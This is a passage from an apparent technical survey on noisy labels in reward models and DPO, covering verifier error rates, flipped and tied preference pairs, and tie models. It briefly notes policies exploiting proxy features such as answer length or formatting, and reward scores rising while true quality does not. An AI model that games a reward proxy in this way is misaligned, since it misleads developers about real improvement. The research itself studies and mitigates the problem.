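A stronger model does not solve the problem either, because it repairs more errors. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used seven models to write continuations and compared the resulting labels with human ones. The labels matched in 61% to 67% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter general model did worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. They then had a judge look for continuations that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement to only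 67% to 71%.

The errors depend on how well the model can solve the question. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four models to locate the first error in 3,400 solutions that people had already checked, and measured each model's success rate by having it answer every question 16 times. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the model rarely solved, where it often failed to reach the right answer even from correct steps. Labels that placed the error too late followed a different pattern in each model. For a strong Qwen mathematics model, they were concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake, while for a Llama model they were spread more evenly.

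Labels were most accurate on questions that the model usually solved. When a label on one of these questions misplaced an error, it usually put it slightly too late. Ding and colleagues therefore favour questions with high success rates and use softer labels for the two steps before the apparent error. They also divide a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question. If 30% of continuations from a step succeed and the model solves the question 40% of the time from the start, the step scores 0.75 rather than 0.30. However, selecting questions by success rate leaves out the hardest ones, where a developer may most need step labels.

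### Requiring agreement with a judge

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested whether a second source of labels could remove these errors. They first trained process reward models on three kinds of labels: continuation, judge and human. The continuation and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from a separate set of about 264,000.

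| Training labels | Locating errors (F1) | Correct olympiad solutions accepted | Right final answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Judge | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| Human | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines a model's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with its accuracy at accepting solutions without errors. The model trained on the continuation labels was the worst at locating errors. It rejected most of the correct olympiad solutions, which fits SCAN's finding that these labels place errors too early on hard questions.

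The same model was slightly better than the others at choosing the answer with the right final result from eight candidates. Continuation labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is different from whether a step is correct. But the differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three models, at 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if the judge's label for the location of the first error matched the label from the continuations. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. Two labels that differ by a single step count as disagreement, even though one of them may be right, so the 60% that failed is not an error rate.

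The model trained on the filtered set located errors much better than the one trained on all the continuation labels, but only about as well as the one trained on the judge's labels alone. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the judge rather than from requiring the two labels to agree. The filter reduces the amount of training data, but the developer still has to label every solution both ways first.

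### How often verifiers are wrong

Checking answers against a known solution avoids some of a judge's mistakes, but a verifier can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and describe verifier errors with two rates:

- the false positive rate (a), which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts
- the false negative rate (b), which is the share of correct answers that it rejects

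Many published figures use a different denominator. In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones, so the false negative rate could be much lower. A model had written about a million answers, four to each of more than 250,000 problems. If the checker rightly accepted 700,000 of them, it rejected 87,000 of 787,000 correct answers, a false negative rate of 11%. The main causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

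Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on four sets of questions. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the most difficult set. On general science questions, the rejection rate for correct answers was above 40%. The rate also rose when more capable models wrote the answers, because these models solve questions whose answers are harder to compare.

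A checker with 99% precision can have a false positive rate above 1%. For example, if 80% of answers are correct and the checker rejects 14% of those, its precision is still 99% when it accepts about 3.5% of the wrong answers. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the known one.

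Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and mostly err by accepting wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Of the programs that passed those tests, 15.3% failed a larger set of about 105 tests per problem. The larger set is also sometimes wrong. Zhang audited 2,821 programs from a training run, all of which had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Only 48% were clearly wrong (95% confidence interval 36% to 61%). The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits.

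Partial checks can miss far more wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the share of wrong answers that three kinds of verifier catch, and the share they miss is the false positive rate. Public code tests accepted 9% to 18% of wrong programs, while constraint checks accepted 44% to 65% of wrong solutions to logic puzzles. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems accepted 87% to 91% of the wrong ones.

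Model verifiers differ widely in whether they make more false positives or false negatives. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, had a higher rate of false negatives (39.2%) than false positives (2.0%), although the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted ones.

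Legal answers are harder to match by rule, so *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge that saw the official answer, and compared its verdicts with people's. The judge and the people both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. Only the judge accepted 0.9%, and only the people accepted 10.8%. People accepted 72.0% in total and rejected 28.0%, so the judge's false positive rate was 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2% and its false negative rate was 10.8 / 72.0 = 15%. The judge tended to reject answers that were accurate but not specific enough.

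### From single answers to pairs

A verifier's two error rates determine how often it reverses, misses or invents a preference. Suppose that one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and that errors on the two are independent. The possible outcomes are:

- **Right order:** the verifier marks both answers correctly, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b).
- **Reversed pair:** the verifier marks both incorrectly, with probability ab.
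- **Missed preference:** the verifier accepts both or rejects both, with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

The noise rate among the pairs that the verifier orders is

ε = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If both answers are correct, the verifier produces a false preference when it rejects exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b). If both are wrong, the probability is 2a(1 − a). The table gives these probabilities for four of the verifiers above.

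| Verifier | a | b | Reversed | Missed | Invented, both correct | Invented, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 10% | 19% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 5% | 39% | 27% | 45% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 1% | 40% | 48% | 4% |
| Judge, legal answers | 3.2% | 15.0% | 0.5% | 17% | 26% | 6% |

A verifier reverses a pair only when it misjudges both answers, so verifiers miss or invent preferences far more often than they reverse them. Even the language model that accepts a third of wrong answers has a noise rate of only 9%.

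The noise rate doesn't count invented preferences, which can be far more common than reversed ones. Suppose a policy answers half of all questions correctly, each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and the developer draws 1,000 pairs. On average, 500 pairs have one correct answer, 250 have two and 250 have none. The language model puts 278 pairs in the right order, reverses 27 and invents 179 preferences, so invented preferences make up 37% of the training set.

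A verifier that never reverses a pair can do even worse by this measure. If the policy is right 90% of the time, 810 of every 1,000 pairs have two correct answers and 180 have one. The rule-based checker orders 161 of the 180 correctly, but it also ranks one answer above the other in 151 of the 810, so 48% of the training pairs express a preference between two correct answers. Most of these preferences would reflect format or notation, which a policy can learn to favor. The developer can avoid the problem by drawing more pairs from questions the policy often gets wrong, or by using a second verifier to recheck rejected answers.

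The independence assumption is doubtful because answers to the same question are checked against the same known answer and often share a format. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on a small model's answers to the same question. If the same correlation held between two correct answers, the rule-based checker would produce a false preference in 9% of such pairs instead of 19%, because it would more often reject both answers.

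Shared causes can also increase reversals. If the known answer is wrong, the verifier rejects a correct answer and accepts one that repeats the mistake, so a single error reverses the pair. The formula ab does not cover this case, and a developer should therefore check the known answers separately from the program that compares them.

### Grounded answers and correct answers

Developers often judge answers written from retrieved documents against another reference, groundedness, which is how well the documents support an answer. Groundedness and correctness can rank a pair differently. Suppose a retrieved page wrongly gives 1936 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. One answer repeats that year and cites the page, while another gives 1937 from memory. The first is better grounded, but the second is correct.

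The two references can also give different labels when the documents do not contain the answer. If the question asks for a date, a reply that the documents do not give it is better by groundedness, while an unsupported but correct "1937" is better by correctness. As with relevance and utility, which label is wrong depends on the developer's goal.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built a dataset that prioritises groundedness. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and prepared six sets of passages for each question. Three sets included the supporting passage among distractors, and three left it out. Four language models answered from each set, and a judge labelled the 2,400 answers.

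When the supporting passage was present, the following rules decided each pair, in this order:

1. An attempted answer beats a refusal.
2. A better-supported answer beats a less well-supported one.
3. A correct answer beats an incorrect one.
4. A complete answer beats an incomplete one.

The first difference between two answers decided which one won, so a fully supported but incorrect answer beat a correct one with partial support. When the passage was missing, a refusal beat any attempted answer, even a correct one. Comparing these labels with correctness would count such choices as reversals, even though the judge followed the rules.

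Four answers to each of 600 question and passage combinations gave 3,600 comparisons. Franzone and colleagues dropped 2,380 ties, or 66%, which left 1,220 pairs. Such coarse labels can be expected to produce many ties. If the passage is missing and all four models refuse, for example, all six comparisons are tied.

The researchers also rebuilt the pairs from other judges' labels, which preserved the direction of 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs and reversed 1.2%. The result shows that the labels do not depend much on the choice of judge, but no legal expert checked the individual labels, and different judges can make the same errors. The result also does not cover the comparisons the first judge had tied, some of which another judge might have ordered.

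A reward model can also learn to choose by length, because refusals are often shorter than unsupported answers and complete answers are often longer than incomplete ones. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%. Franzone and colleagues then rewrote refusals and rejected answers to make the lengths more similar, and training on the rewritten pairs brought accuracy to 81.8%.

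Training on general pairs also helped. ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs that test refusal, support, completeness and brevity in answers based on retrieved text. Before training, most of the 14 open models that Franzone and colleagues tried on it did only slightly better than guessing. Training Ministral-8B on these general pairs alone raised its accuracy on the legal pairs to 67.6%, and combining them with the length-balanced legal pairs raised it to 84.9%. According to Franzone and colleagues, an earlier project, RAGferee, also found that reward models trained for answers based on retrieved text did better than general-purpose judges.

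Better judgement of groundedness improved the choice of correct answers on some tasks more than others. Before training, Ministral-8B almost always chose "yes" on yes-or-no questions about US housing law. After training, its average accuracy across questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no" rose from 50.2% to 67.4%. On US bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

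## What randomly reversed labels do to reward models and policies

With unlimited data, random flips at a fixed rate ε would shrink the margin between two answers without changing their order. In experiments on real, limited training sets, some reward models hardly get worse, while some policies lose nearly everything they had gained.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. The earlier formula for the observed probability then rearranges to

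observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flips therefore shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor. This factor is positive when ε is below one half, so most labels for a pair still favour the better answer.

A reward model learns a margin equal to the logarithm of the odds. If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The margin falls from log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The table shows the learned margin for three strengths of preference.

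| People who prefer A | True margin | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Random flips shrink the reward margins of clear preferences the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no margin can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so the margins for 90% and 99% preferences differ by only 0.3 instead of 2.4.

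The shrunken margins also no longer add up. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, A should beat C by about 4.4. After 20% flips, the labels imply margins of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, which no three scores can fit exactly. The reward model's scores can only approximate these margins, but they still rank the answers correctly if the data compare every pair equally often.

### How much more data noisy labels need

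To find the better answer, a developer has to distinguish the observed probability from one half. With n independent labels, the sampling error is about 0.5 / √n. Flips shrink the distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the sampling error has to shrink by the same factor. This multiplies the number of labels needed by

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

| Labels flipped | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
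|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The formula is accurate for close pairs but underestimates the number of labels needed for clear ones, because flips also make a nearly unanimous vote more variable. When 20% of labels are flipped, estimating a 90% preference with the same precision takes 5.9 times as many labels, compared with the formula's 2.8.

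Im and Li derive the same factor for DPO and related losses. In their model, the prompts form two clusters of vectors. One of two single-token answers is better for every prompt in the first cluster, and the other answer is better for every prompt in the second. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The number of training pairs N needed to keep errors rare grows at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²), leaving out logarithmic factors. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero as long as

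ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N) )

where O(…) stands for a quantity of that size, up to a constant. Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore roughly halves the gap between the highest tolerable noise rate and one half. Close to one half, the error rate rises in a nearly straight line to 50%. The guarantee covers only a limited number of training steps, before the loss has moved far from its starting value.

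### Two findings from 2024 that seem to conflict

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped some of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance hardly changed until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had with the original labels.

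That measure understates the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that drops from 70% to 66.5% keeps 95% of its accuracy but loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it kept only 79% of its accuracy, it would be right on 55% of pairs.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reached the more worrying conclusion that a rise of ten percentage points in the noise rate could lower a policy's win rate by 30 points. They trained the policy, a model with 770 million parameters, with DPO to summarize Reddit posts or to reply as an assistant. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct labels before they added noise, and later judged whether the trained policy's answers beat those of the starting model.

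The win rate fell by 20 to 30 points only when the noise rate was above 40%. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. The trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, and training made it worse only at 50%.

The derivation predicts a curve of this shape. Going from 10% to 20% flipped labels reduces 1 − 2ε from 0.8 to 0.6, which removes a quarter of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 0.2. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing Shen and colleagues' result at 30% with Gao and colleagues' result above 40%.

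Percentages from different studies may also refer to different kinds of noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained with some of its labels replaced by random ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. A random label matches the original about half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses only about a quarter of them, and the model would have learned nothing if half had been reversed.

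### Order and margin

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, so accuracy can stay stable while the margin, the gap between the two scores, collapses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both, using 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between assistant answers. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. But the model's average margin had already halved with about 16% flipped.

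For a second model with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved when about 33% of labels were flipped, later than the derived limit of 25% for any single pair. The 33% estimate may be imprecise because it comes from a curve fitted to only five noise levels, but the larger model may also have kept wider margins than its labels justified.

Accuracy can also change little when the ordering of many individual pairs changes. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, and some would probably have occurred in any retraining.

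Shen and colleagues saw the margins shrink too. As they added flips, the probability that the reward model gave to the better answer moved towards 50%. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, this reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped.

The most likely explanation is that the original model was overconfident on the test pairs and the flips reduced its confidence, which does not mean that they made the model better. The same flips would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident, so that it gave a probability of 74% to an answer that 90% of people prefer. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model can reach a calibration error of zero by always predicting the average label. With shuffled pairs, that means predicting 50% for every pair, which is useless for choosing an answer.

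### Easy and hard test pairs

The difficulty of the test pairs can matter more than the noise rate. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) trained a model that turns written opinions into vectors, so that opinions the same person would endorse lie close together. Each training example contained an opinion, a match that expressed the same view in different words, and a distractor that reversed the view but kept most of the wording. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and swapped the match and the distractor in a random share of the 750 examples.

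The table shows how often the model ranked the preferred text above the other. The natural items came from 11 datasets of real online discussions, and the researchers built the hard items the same way as the training examples.

| Training examples swapped | Natural items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| 0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
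| 50% | 65.6% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 61.2% | 17.3% |

Swapping the labels on 30% of the examples lowered the score by 0.8 points on natural items and 15.9 points on hard ones. The drops differ partly because training without swaps had added only 3.4 points on natural items, compared with 31.7 on hard ones. The swaps removed about a quarter of the gain on natural items and half on hard ones. With 50% swapped, the model scored the same as before training. With 90% swapped, it chose the distractor on most hard items, as the derivation predicts for noise rates above one half.

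People who agree often use similar words, so a model can do fairly well on natural items by comparing the wording. On hard items the wording suggests the wrong answer, and the model succeeds only if it has learned what it was meant to learn from the labels. Wu's reward models relied on surface features in a similar way. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random flips weaken the evidence about quality that would otherwise outweigh length, even though the flips themselves do not favour long answers.

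Im and Li tested their theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about AI behaviour. For one behaviour, willingness to make acausal trades, the model's vectors for the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy held up until the noise rate was high. For another, the desire to remove safety precautions, the vectors were closer together, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as noise increased. DPO and two related losses gave the same pattern.

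The separation also depends on the model. On the harder behaviour, the distance between the average vectors was 3.3 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 for its instruction-tuned version. Models with larger distances were also more robust to flipped labels. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training, since a small one suggests that wrong labels will do more damage. However, their statements have only two possible replies, so the measure may be less informative for long, open-ended answers.

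### When the model memorises its labels

The derivation assumes that the model averages over many labels for the same pair or for similar ones. In the example with p = 0.9 and 20% flips, the margin settles at 1.05, where the gradients from the 74% of labels that favour A and the 26% that favour B cancel. But most datasets have only one label per pair. The loss for a single label, −log σ(margin), keeps falling however large the margin grows in the direction of the label. A flexible model that can treat each pair separately will therefore lower its training loss by memorising every label, including the flipped ones.

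Flipped labels also have more influence as training goes on. Suppose the model has learned a margin of 3 in the correct direction on every pair, and 20% of the labels are flipped. The gradient's size is 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95 for a flipped one, so the flipped labels account for 83% of the total gradient size. In a simple model, this only stops the margins from growing, but a flexible model can fit individual flipped pairs and may then misjudge new pairs that resemble them.

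The model cannot reliably avoid this by working out which labels are flipped. Of 100 labels in the example, 26 favour B, of which 18 are flips and 8 are the real choices of people who preferred B. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the limit for a single label. If correct and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even an observer who knows the true margin will misclassify the label with a probability of at least

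1 / (1 + e^|margin|)

This is 10% for a margin of 2.20 and 38% for a margin of 0.5. To identify every flip in a dataset of n pairs, the margins would have to grow in proportion to log n.

Shen and colleagues' results suggest that flips do more harm than the data formula implies. By that formula, a dataset with 30% flips should be about as useful as 16% of the same data with its original labels. On HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% of the pairs, depending on the model, were enough for a reward model to reach more than 95% of its full accuracy. With all the pairs and 30% flips, however, the models reached only 79% to 93%. A 7-billion-parameter base model, which could memorise more than the smaller ones, had the lowest figure. Its chat version had the highest, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

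DPO seems especially vulnerable to randomly flipped labels. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 12,000 single-turn pairs with random flips, once with DPO and once as a separate reward model. The last column of the table comes from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which reports DPO results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF.

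| Labels flipped | DPO, Llama 2 | Separate reward model, Llama 2 | DPO, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 63.3% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 92.7% | 62.9% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 90.2% | 58.5% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 86.3% | 57.0% |

With 40% of labels flipped, DPO on Llama 2 was barely better than guessing, while the separate reward model was still right on 86% of pairs. The first two columns are only roughly comparable, because Kong and colleagues describe the DPO figure as the policy's win rate against the chosen answers and the other as the reward model's accuracy on test pairs. But the reward model learned from equally noisy data, so a lack of information in the labels cannot explain DPO's poor result. Memorisation is a more likely cause, since DPO can fit each label by changing the probabilities of the particular words in the two answers. The decline on Pythia was much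 gentler, but Pythia had less accuracy to lose. Flips that depended on answer length damaged Pythia's accuracy far more than random flips did.

Training length explains some of the other differences. Blair and colleagues trained for only 46 steps, so their model saw each example about once. Wu's reward models also went through the data once, so neither experiment left much opportunity for memorising. But repeated passes do not always lead to a collapse. The reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* went through its data five times and lost less than nine points with half its labels replaced.

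Stopping training early would limit memorising, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that policies with a higher DPO loss on held-out pairs tended to have better win rates, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss would tend to select a worse policy.

### When a policy is optimised against the score

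A policy depends on the size of the margins as well as their order. Under the penalized objective, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(margin / β). With β = 1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds by nine, while the shrunken margin of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer could compensate by lowering β, but this would also amplify the random errors in the scores. Shrunken margins are one reason why flips that hardly change a reward model's accuracy can still weaken the policy.

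Optimisation also selects for the highest-scoring answers. On an ordinary test pair, the reward model compares two given answers, but a policy that chooses from many candidates is more likely to find one that scores well by mistake. Such mistakes are more likely when the true margins are smaller.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study this cost as regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward instead of the best one. They prove that

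regret ≤ c · (squared error of the estimated rewards)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

where c is a constant. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best answer is rarely in a close contest with another. If c is 1 and the squared error is 0.01, the bound is 0.22 for α = 0 and 0.10 for α = 0.5, and it approaches 0.01 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a moderate error in the scores then seldom changes which answer comes first. Random flips bring all the observed probabilities closer to one half, so the same amount of data gives a less accurate estimate of the rewards.

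Their experiment used 16,384 simulated comparisons between two actions. In 10% to 80% of the training comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 40% and 60%. On average, a label drawn this way is equally likely to favor either action, so this is equivalent to flipping 5% to 40% of the labels at random. As the share of replaced probabilities rose, regret on clean test data increased and varied more between runs.

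Wu tested selection with real text. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels each picked their highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward model trained on the original labels then judged the chosen answers. The more labels Wu flipped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random choice, and at 50% the improvement disappeared. The judge was trained on HH-RLHF, so the test measures agreement with that model, not with people.

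This failure did not show in the flipped reward models' own scores. For each model, including the one trained on 50% flips, the score of the chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any set of scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watches only the reward during optimisation would therefore see it rise steadily even if the policy were not improving.

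## What tied pairs do in training and how to model them

Swapping the labels corrects a reversed pair, but it can't correct an invented preference between two equally good items. The correct margin between those items is zero, but the reward-model and DPO losses always decrease as the margin grows in the direction of the label.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, give an example from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4. Two answers correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. One ends with the line "Confidence: 95%", and that one is labelled as chosen. The answers do not differ in quality, so training on the pair can only teach a model to favour accidental features such as the extra line.

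Ties also influence training for longer than clear pairs do. The gradient from a clear pair shrinks as the model learns which response is preferred, but a tie whose margin stays near zero keeps a gradient of size 0.5.

### Random winners and soft labels

If a coin toss picks the winner of each tie, half of the labels push the margin up and half push it down. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the two losses. The average push on a margin m is then

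−½ tanh(m / 2)

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals zero at zero. There is no push at a margin of zero, and any other margin shrinks. DPO starts with every margin at zero, so random ties hold the policy near its starting point.

A soft label of one half has the same average effect as choosing the winner of a tied pair at random. It applies half of the loss for each direction to every tied pair, which removes the random choice. This matters when each pair has only one label, because a flexible model can memorise random winners just as it memorises flipped labels.

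Training on ties can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mainly determined which hotel was better, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, also tended to favour that hotel in the training data. To make a tie, they copied the better hotel's profile and replaced only the irrelevant fields. Any margin between the two profiles then came from those fields, and training on the tie reduced that margin.

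The test used hotels whose irrelevant fields pointed to the worse choice. The model chose correctly 74.6% of the time when trained with 500 randomly drawn ties, and 92.1% of the time when trained with the 500 ties that had the largest margins under a model trained without ties. Moya and colleagues knew these pairs were tied because they built them. A developer who collects ties from a proxy will include some real preferences that the proxy missed, and training will weaken those preferences too.

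### What dropping ties leaves out

Most developers drop ties. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar answers, and that Qwen2's paired only the best and worst of several answers. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a score gap below 1.0. When they trained the same model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap sizes, wider gaps gave better results. *Less is More* (2025) likewise found that the training loss fell much more slowly on pairs with margins near zero.

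Dropping ties leaves only pairs with a winner, so the training data contain no examples of differences that do not matter. Chen and colleagues tested a translation model trained with DPO on clear pairs only. On ties from new sentences, its margins averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it gave most ties a nearly certain winner. Adding ties to the training data reduced the standard deviation to 4.8.

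Selecting pairs with wide quality gaps can also widen other differences between the answers. *Olmo 3* describes a first set of judged pairs that failed, probably because strong models had written most of the answers, which therefore differed little in quality. The developers then included answers from weaker models for every prompt and always rejected the worst one. But judges tend to favour longer answers and larger models tend to write them, so the policy also learned to write longer answers.

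Pang and colleagues suggest keeping close pairs but training on them differently. They trained with DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.5. On the other 7,387 pairs, they used supervised fine-tuning, which makes the chosen answer more probable and ignores the rejected one. This worked better than discarding the close pairs. The gain therefore shows that the chosen answers were worth imitating, but not that they were better than the rejected ones.

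### Two models that allow a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago, and Chen and colleagues built two of these extensions into DPO. As before, m is the margin r_A − r_B.

**Rao-Kupper (1967):**

P(A beats B) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

**Davidson (1970):**

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2ν e^(−m/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−m/2) / (1 + e^(−m) + 2ν e^(−m/2))

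Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than a threshold α. Davidson kept the Bradley-Terry ratio of A's winning probability to B's, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two, with ν as the constant of proportionality. In each model, a larger parameter produces more ties, and setting it to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen and colleagues set Rao-Kupper's α to log 3, or about 1.1, and Davidson's ν to 1, so that two equally good items tie half the time. At a margin of 2, Rao-Kupper then gives A a 71% chance of winning, a 25% chance of a tie and a 4% chance of losing. Davidson gives 53%, 39% and 7%.

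The loss for a pair marked as a tie is −log P(tie). The table compares its effect on the margin with the effects of the other treatments. A positive value means A's lead widens, and a negative value means it narrows.

| Current margin | A labelled the winner | Random winner (average) or soft label | Rao-Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
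| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

For Rao-Kupper, the push on the margin m is σ(α − m) − σ(α + m), which is zero when m is zero. The second term is larger when m is positive (A leads) and smaller when m is negative (B leads), so the margin moves towards zero in both cases.

A soft label affects tied pairs in much the same way as the tie models do. The tie models differ more in how they treat clear pairs. At a margin of 3, a clear pair still pushes the margin up by 0.13 under Rao-Kupper and 0.18 under Davidson, compared with 0.05 under Bradley-Terry. Margins on clear pairs therefore keep growing for longer, which partly offsets the restraint from the ties.

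Modelling ties also avoids a bias in the reward margins. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider labellers who follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to pick a winner, and so toss a coin for each tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their labels learns

learned margin = m + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) e^(−m)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ e^(−m))], where θ = e^α

With θ = 3, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.77 and a true margin of 3 becomes 2.54. The margin never shrinks by more than log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.51 here. Random flips are worse for clear preferences because they limit how large the margin can get.

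A tie model can fit the data poorly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's tie model with simple rules, such as counting a tie as half a win for each side, and found that Davidson's model performed unexpectedly poorly.

### The 2024 translation and summarization experiments

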